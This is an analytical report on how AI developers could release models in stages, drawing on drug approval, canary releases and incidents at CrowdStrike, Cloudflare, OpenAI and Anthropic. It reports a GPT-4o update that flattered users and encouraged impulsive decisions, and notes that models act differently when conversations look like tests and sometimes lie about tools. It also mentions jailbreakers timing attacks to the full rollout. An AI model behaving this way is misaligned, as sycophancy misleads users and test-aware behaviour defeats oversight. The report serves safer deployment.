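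Policy is still generally moving toward faster and more flexible approval. In July 2026, the US health department promoted Operation Trialblazer, a plan to speed up drug research (Bilodeau, *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, 2026). In October, the FDA announced that it would "reimagine" how it regulates treatments for rare diseases (Jensen, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, 2026). Meanwhile, the agency is short of reviewers. It had more than 1,000 open jobs in November after a mass departure of staff in 2025 (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026).

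### Drug-style approval for AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar system for frontier models, limited to the largest AI projects. A developer would need a regulator's permission before a large training run and again before deployment, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Current release decisions have no equivalent to the permission before training, but it makes sense for models that could do damage inside the company.

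*Certified Safe* acknowledges the difficulties, including developers that deploy without permission, the lack of reliable experiments and the problem of defining when a model is ready. It considers some preparations urgent for anyone who wants effective approval rules within the next few years.

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they define approval regulation as a system in which a government license depends on a minimum of experiments. They argue that a simple version would suit frontier AI poorly because the regulated product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, the harms can spread from one person to others, and many companies help build and deploy a system. They don't rule out approval, and they expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to make some of these problems easier.

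The clearest difference today between drug approval and AI release is legal force. Selling an unapproved drug is illegal in the United States, but the voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 gives the government no authority to approve or block a model's launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In this respect it is weaker than the drug law of 1938. To stop Claude Fable 5 that month, the government had to use export controls, which have no procedure for weighing evidence about a model's safety.

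A drug company also can't approve its own product, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether their models meet standards they wrote themselves. An outside regulator would remove that conflict of interest but could introduce political ones. Newsday's commentary *FDA turmoil* (2026) argues that the Trump administration has tied certain drug approvals to political considerations. Staff at the government's AI testing center, meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The FDA's recent history suggests that an AI regulator would need enough staff and protection from both politicians and developers.

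Drug regulators also judge a more stable product. A pill contains the same molecule after approval as it did in the trials, whereas Anthropic changed Fable's filters three times between July 1 and September 1, and customers can connect a model to new tools at any time. But the FDA has ways to deal with change. Drug companies need advance permission for major manufacturing changes but can report minor ones once a year. Makers of medical devices that contain AI can get a plan for future updates approved together with the device. The agency had cleared more than 800 AI devices by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. An AI regulator could likewise approve a schedule of access tiers and the test results required for each, so that the developer wouldn't need separate approval for each tier.

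The lack of an adversary in drug trials is a more serious problem for the analogy. Diseases don't deliberately change to defeat a drug, although bacteria do evolve resistance. Clinical trials have been a poor guide to deliberate misuse by people. The FDA approved the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1995 as a slow-release tablet, but users soon learned to crush it and get the whole dose at once. In 2010 the maker introduced a tablet that was harder to crush, and some users switched to heroin. A larger trial in patients who took the tablets as directed would not have predicted any of this.

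Drug trials also differ in that the volunteers take most of the risk and have agreed to it. If a company gives a hacking model to 20 customers, the people at risk are mostly outsiders who have not agreed to it, so a small first stage is harder to justify ethically than a phase 1 trial of the same size.

Drug development is also far too slow to copy directly. It took a median of 10 years from start to finish in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) adds that this equals the slowest point of the past decade. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after first announcing that the model might be over its "Critical" threshold.

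But most of those ten years go to recruiting patients, waiting for results and the gaps between trials, not to the regulator's review. In December 2020, the FDA authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the company applied, based on a trial with about 44,000 participants. Many tests of an AI model take hours or days, so an outside reviewer could check them without adding years. Trials with people are harder to speed up. The laboratory trial with 153 novices ran for about two months, longer than OpenAI took to test and release Astra.

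## What gradual software releases show

Drug companies take years to move a drug from a few volunteers to the public. Companies that run large online services release software changes in similar stages within hours, often several times a day. They use canary releases, sending a change to a small share of traffic first and widening it only if measurements stay normal.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable services, recommends canary releases because, in Google's experience, most incidents begin when someone changes a program or its settings, and tests before a release can't reproduce everything real users do. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. The food-delivery company CloudKitchens uses them for more than 80% of its service releases. In *Deployment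 Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen expect them to become more important as AI writes more code.

### From one percent to everyone

Suppose an online shop handles 10 million requests a day, and one in 1,000 normally fails. Its engineers install a new version of the software on a few computers, called the canary, and send 1% of requests there. They also need a control group that runs the old version at the same time. If they replaced the old version everywhere on Monday and compared that day's failure rate with Sunday's, they couldn't tell whether a change came from the software or from differences in what customers did.

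In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips describe a tool that Google and Netflix built to automate the comparison. It compares the canary with a baseline of newly started copies of the old version, typically with three copies of each version. The computers already serving customers aren't used as the baseline because software that has just started can behave differently from software that has run for days.

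Kayenta then compares the two groups on measures the engineers chose, such as failed requests and response times. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains that Kayenta uses a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the values from both groups together and checks whether one group's measurements tend to rank higher. Kayenta labels each measure, with labels such as "Pass", "High" or "Low", and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, giving some measures more weight than others.

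| Score | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Success | The release continues automatically |
| Marginal | Kayenta can ask a person to decide |
| Failure | The engineers' system restores the old version |

The engineers set the cut-offs in advance. This links graded evidence to exposure more directly than any of the AI safety frameworks does, and a doubtful result gets its own response. But a score of 95 means that the weighted measures looked mostly normal, not that the release has a 95% chance of being safe.

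Google recommends releasing a new version to a very small group first and watching for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, because nobody yet knows how the version will behave. If that stage goes well, engineers widen the release to a larger group, which can reveal subtler problems.

A small first group also limits the damage. If the new version fails on 20% of requests and the engineers need ten minutes to notice and reverse it, a full release causes about 14,000 failures, compared with about 700 for a 5% canary. If the shop promises that 99.8% of requests will succeed, at most 20,000 can fail each day. About 10,000 fail anyway, so only the full release would break the promise.

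### How many requests the comparison needs

A fault that breaks a fifth of all requests is obvious almost immediately, but a smaller one takes longer to distinguish from chance. If the failure rate rises from p₁ to p₂, the number of requests needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real rise of that size, at 80%. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the formula gives about 24,000 requests in each group. The shop's 1% canary receives 100,000 requests a day, so it reaches that number in less than six hours.

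| Rise in the failure rate | Requests needed in each group | Time with a 1% canary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 20% | A few dozen | Less than a minute |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | About half an hour |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 24,000 | Under 6 hours |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 240,000 | More than 2 days |
| 1 to 2 in 10 million | 240 million | More than 6 years |

By the time the canary has received 24,000 requests, the fault has caused about 24 extra failures. In a full release, it would have caused about 2,400 in the same period.

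Checking more measures requires more data, and Google suggests using no more than about a dozen. If each of 12 independent measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good release has a 46% chance of setting off at least one. Engineers who stop canaries too often because of false alarms may start ignoring the results. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the engineers would need about 41,000 requests in each group, which takes ten hours. Checking the results every few minutes also adds false alarms, unless the engineers use a test designed for repeated checks, like Wald's.

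The sample also has to resemble normal use. Six quiet hours at night can provide enough requests but miss a fault that appears only under heavy load.

Canary releases work best when failures are common, show up quickly in the measurements and stop when engineers restore the old version. Google's calculation covers only whether a service is available, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks, which restoring the old version can't undo.

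### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

Releasing software in stages protects a service only if every dangerous change goes through the stages. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon sensor, a program that watches computers for attacks. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million Windows devices.

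CrowdStrike already released the sensor's software in stages (CrowdStrike, 2024). Its own staff used each new version first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty update was a file of patterns for the existing software to look for, and CrowdStrike did not stage those files in the same way.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a kind of pattern the company introduced that February. Its definition had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything. CrowdStrike's tests and its first several updates all used wildcards there. One of the July 19 patterns required a particular value in the last field, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows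 crashed.

The successful earlier updates provided no evidence about this fault because none of them used the 21st field, and more updates like them would not have revealed it. Similarly, problem-free sessions with vetted users provide little evidence about a weakness that only an attacker would look for.

A canary release of the July file would probably have caught the fault, since computers crashed soon after receiving it. If 1% of the devices had received the file first, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. CrowdStrike withdrew the file quickly, but that didn't restart computers that had already crashed. About 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days later.

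CrowdStrike now sends new patterns to a canary group and then to successively wider "rings", monitoring for a period after each step. Customers can also choose when and where to install the patterns. The company also fixed the mismatch and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list.

### Cloudflare's settings

On November 18, 2025, a similar gap caused an outage at Cloudflare, and visitors to many of the websites whose traffic it carries saw error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) called it the company's worst outage since 2019.

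Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to tell human visitors from bots. Every five minutes, the company generates a new file listing the features the model should examine and sends it to its whole network. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database, which filled the file with duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software could handle at most 200. When the duplicates pushed the count past 200, the software failed on machines around the world.

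Cloudflare's engineers were introducing the database change gradually, but this gave little protection because the resulting file went straight to the whole network. It also made the problem harder to diagnose. The file was good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare at first suspected an attack.

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare had another outage, which affected 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. It had rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

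Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces both outages to changes in settings, which the company sent everywhere within seconds so that it could respond quickly to attackers. It released new software more gradually, first to its own employees, then to free users and then to growing shares of other customers. By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended gradual release, health checks and automatic rollback to the settings of products that handle customer traffic. If a new settings file is unreadable, the software now keeps using the old one. If there is no old one, it can let traffic through unchecked.

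AI developers also make both kinds of change. A new model is like new software, and a filter's cut-off or a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) is like a setting. A developer that tests a model with 20 customers for two weeks but changes its filters for everyone at once has the same gap that Cloudflare had.

A developer that wants to move fast, for example after someone publishes a jailbreak, could still apply a new filter to 1% of traffic for ten minutes, long enough to find out whether it blocks a fifth of all harmless requests. Part of Cloudflare's remedy is to let visitors through unchecked when a filter fails, which is usually better for a website than an outage. A developer whose biology filter fails would do better to send those requests to a weaker model.

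### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on a small number of users before giving it to everyone. The test did not prevent the release of a sycophantic model, meaning one that was too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Its automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, users seemed to like the update. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the new model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided that the positive results outweighed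 the testers' impressions, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test would not have helped. Suppose 52% of users preferred the new version. The 95% interval would run from 49% to 55% with 1,000 comparisons, and from 51.7% to 52.3% with 100,000. The larger test would make OpenAI more certain that users liked the update without showing whether it was good for them. OpenAI was also judging the update partly by the kind of signal it now thinks helped cause the problem. In training, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

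The rollout was also too fast for its later stages to reveal much.

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 24 | Started the rollout |
| Friday, 25 | Completed it |
| Saturday and Sunday, 26 and 27 | Monitored use, recognized the problem and changed the system prompt late on Sunday |
| Monday, 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to recognize the fault, but the update had reached all users in about one day. If OpenAI had limited the update to 5% of users over the weekend, the other 95% might never have received it, assuming the smaller group would have produced enough complaints for OpenAI to notice.

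The system prompt reduced much of the harm before the rollback was complete. Because a company can change such a setting everywhere at once, it is useful in an emergency but dangerous in a routine update. Neither the system prompt nor the rollback could undo decisions users had already made on the model's advice.

OpenAI now treats deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It promised to add sycophancy tests and, for some updates, an "alpha" phase for users who want to give detailed feedback. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, but didn't say how many would have to object to stop a release.

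OpenAI described its choice as launching the update or withholding it. But it could also have kept the update in the A/B test while someone wrote an evaluation for the experts' concern, much as Kayenta passes a marginal score to a person. A vague worry is often too weak to justify canceling a release but strong enough to justify a few more days at the current stage.

### Updates at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three separate bugs in ordinary updates at Anthropic also got past the company's checks and made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the system, and deploys changes to small canary groups first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem looked like normal variation at first.

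Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a bug that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. The bug affected 0.8% of the model's requests when it began on August 5. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic later raised the share, which peaked at 16% on August 31. A canary release on August 5 could not have predicted the increase, because the traffic change had not yet been made.

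A fault in 0.8% of requests barely changes the overall average. If the wrong servers doubled the rate of bad answers from 1% to 2%, the overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.008%, and detecting that increase would take about 24 million requests in each group. Comparing the misdirected requests with the others would take about 2,300 in each group, but engineers can make that comparison only if they already suspect the servers.

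Anthropic's tests also missed the decline because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had noticed problems, so even good complaints were hard to investigate. Anthropic responded by using more sensitive tests and running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

In spring 2026, users complained about the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes, none of them to the model.

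| Change | In effect | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Removing old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug removed it again at every later step, so Claude seemed forgetful |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 to 20 | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one test |

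The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline with no clear cause. The change to shorter messages had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time.

The second change shows why the length of a canary release matters as well as its size. A 30-minute canary could not include a session that had been idle for an hour, however many users it included. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as the system takes to finish one piece of work. If an AI agent spends 15 hours on a task, six hours of clean data would not include a finished task.

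For any change that might make Claude less capable, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which the change stays at one stage for a while. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code, because staff who test a different version can miss faults in the public one.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has since developed a way to get some of the same evidence without exposing any users to the new model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's last answer with one from the new model, and counts how often the new answers contain problems such as lying about tools. Google describes a similar method for ordinary software, called traffic teeing, which sends copies of real requests to the new version and discards its responses.

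OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with several versions of GPT-5. For GPT-5.4, it recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behavior before the release. Across all the versions, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. Some of the worst errors were roughly ten times as large. For GPT-5.4, when the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

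The models also rarely identified the simulated conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all traditional tests. This is a considerable advantage because models increasingly behave differently when a conversation looks like a test.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. OpenAI used a second language model to imitate the agent's tools, and replayed 120,000 tasks from its own employees. When the second model had enough information about the original task, a model classifying tasks as simulated or real did little better than chance.

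The method can't measure behavior that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Old conversations also show what people asked an older model. If a new model is the first that can write a working exploit, few of the old requests will come from people who know how to use that ability. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to train on their data, and an attacker can easily opt out.

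### AI harms a canary can catch

The table applies the same reasoning to a model with 10 million sessions a day, released first to a random 1% of users.

| Problem | Would a 1% canary reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Crashes, slow answers or garbled text | Yes, within minutes or hours |
| Too many refusals of harmless requests | Yes, usually within hours |
| Flattery | Only if the developer measures it separately from user satisfaction |
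| Growing emotional dependence on the model | Not in a canary that lasts a few days |
| Serious misuse in one session in 10 million | Rarely, since one case would occur every 100 days on average |
| An attack by someone who waits for the full release | No |

Gradual releases are especially useful for measuring refusals. To detect a rise from 5% to 6% of sessions, the developer needs about 8,200 sessions in each group, which takes two hours to collect. Nearly all flagged sessions are harmless, so a large increase almost entirely affects legitimate users. The developer can therefore use this evidence to adjust a filter, but it needs separate tests to check that the filter still catches attackers.

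Slow harms are hard to detect even when they are common. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A developer could keep a small random group of users on the old model for six months and compare their well-being with that of users on the new one. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace it might replace both models before the results arrived.

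Attackers pose a different problem from software bugs because they can respond to the release plan. A bug appears whether 1% or 100% of users have the new version. An attacker who finds a jailbreak during the canary stage has a good reason to wait until the model reaches everyone, because the developer might notice and fix a jailbreak used earlier. Random selection doesn't keep determined attackers out of the canary. Someone with 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one into a 1% canary, and can use that access to prepare in secret.

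The risk from such attackers may therefore be highest just after the last stage of the rollout, when the canary measurements have all looked normal. A developer that expects this would keep extra reviewers on duty and the previous version ready to restore during the first weeks of full release.
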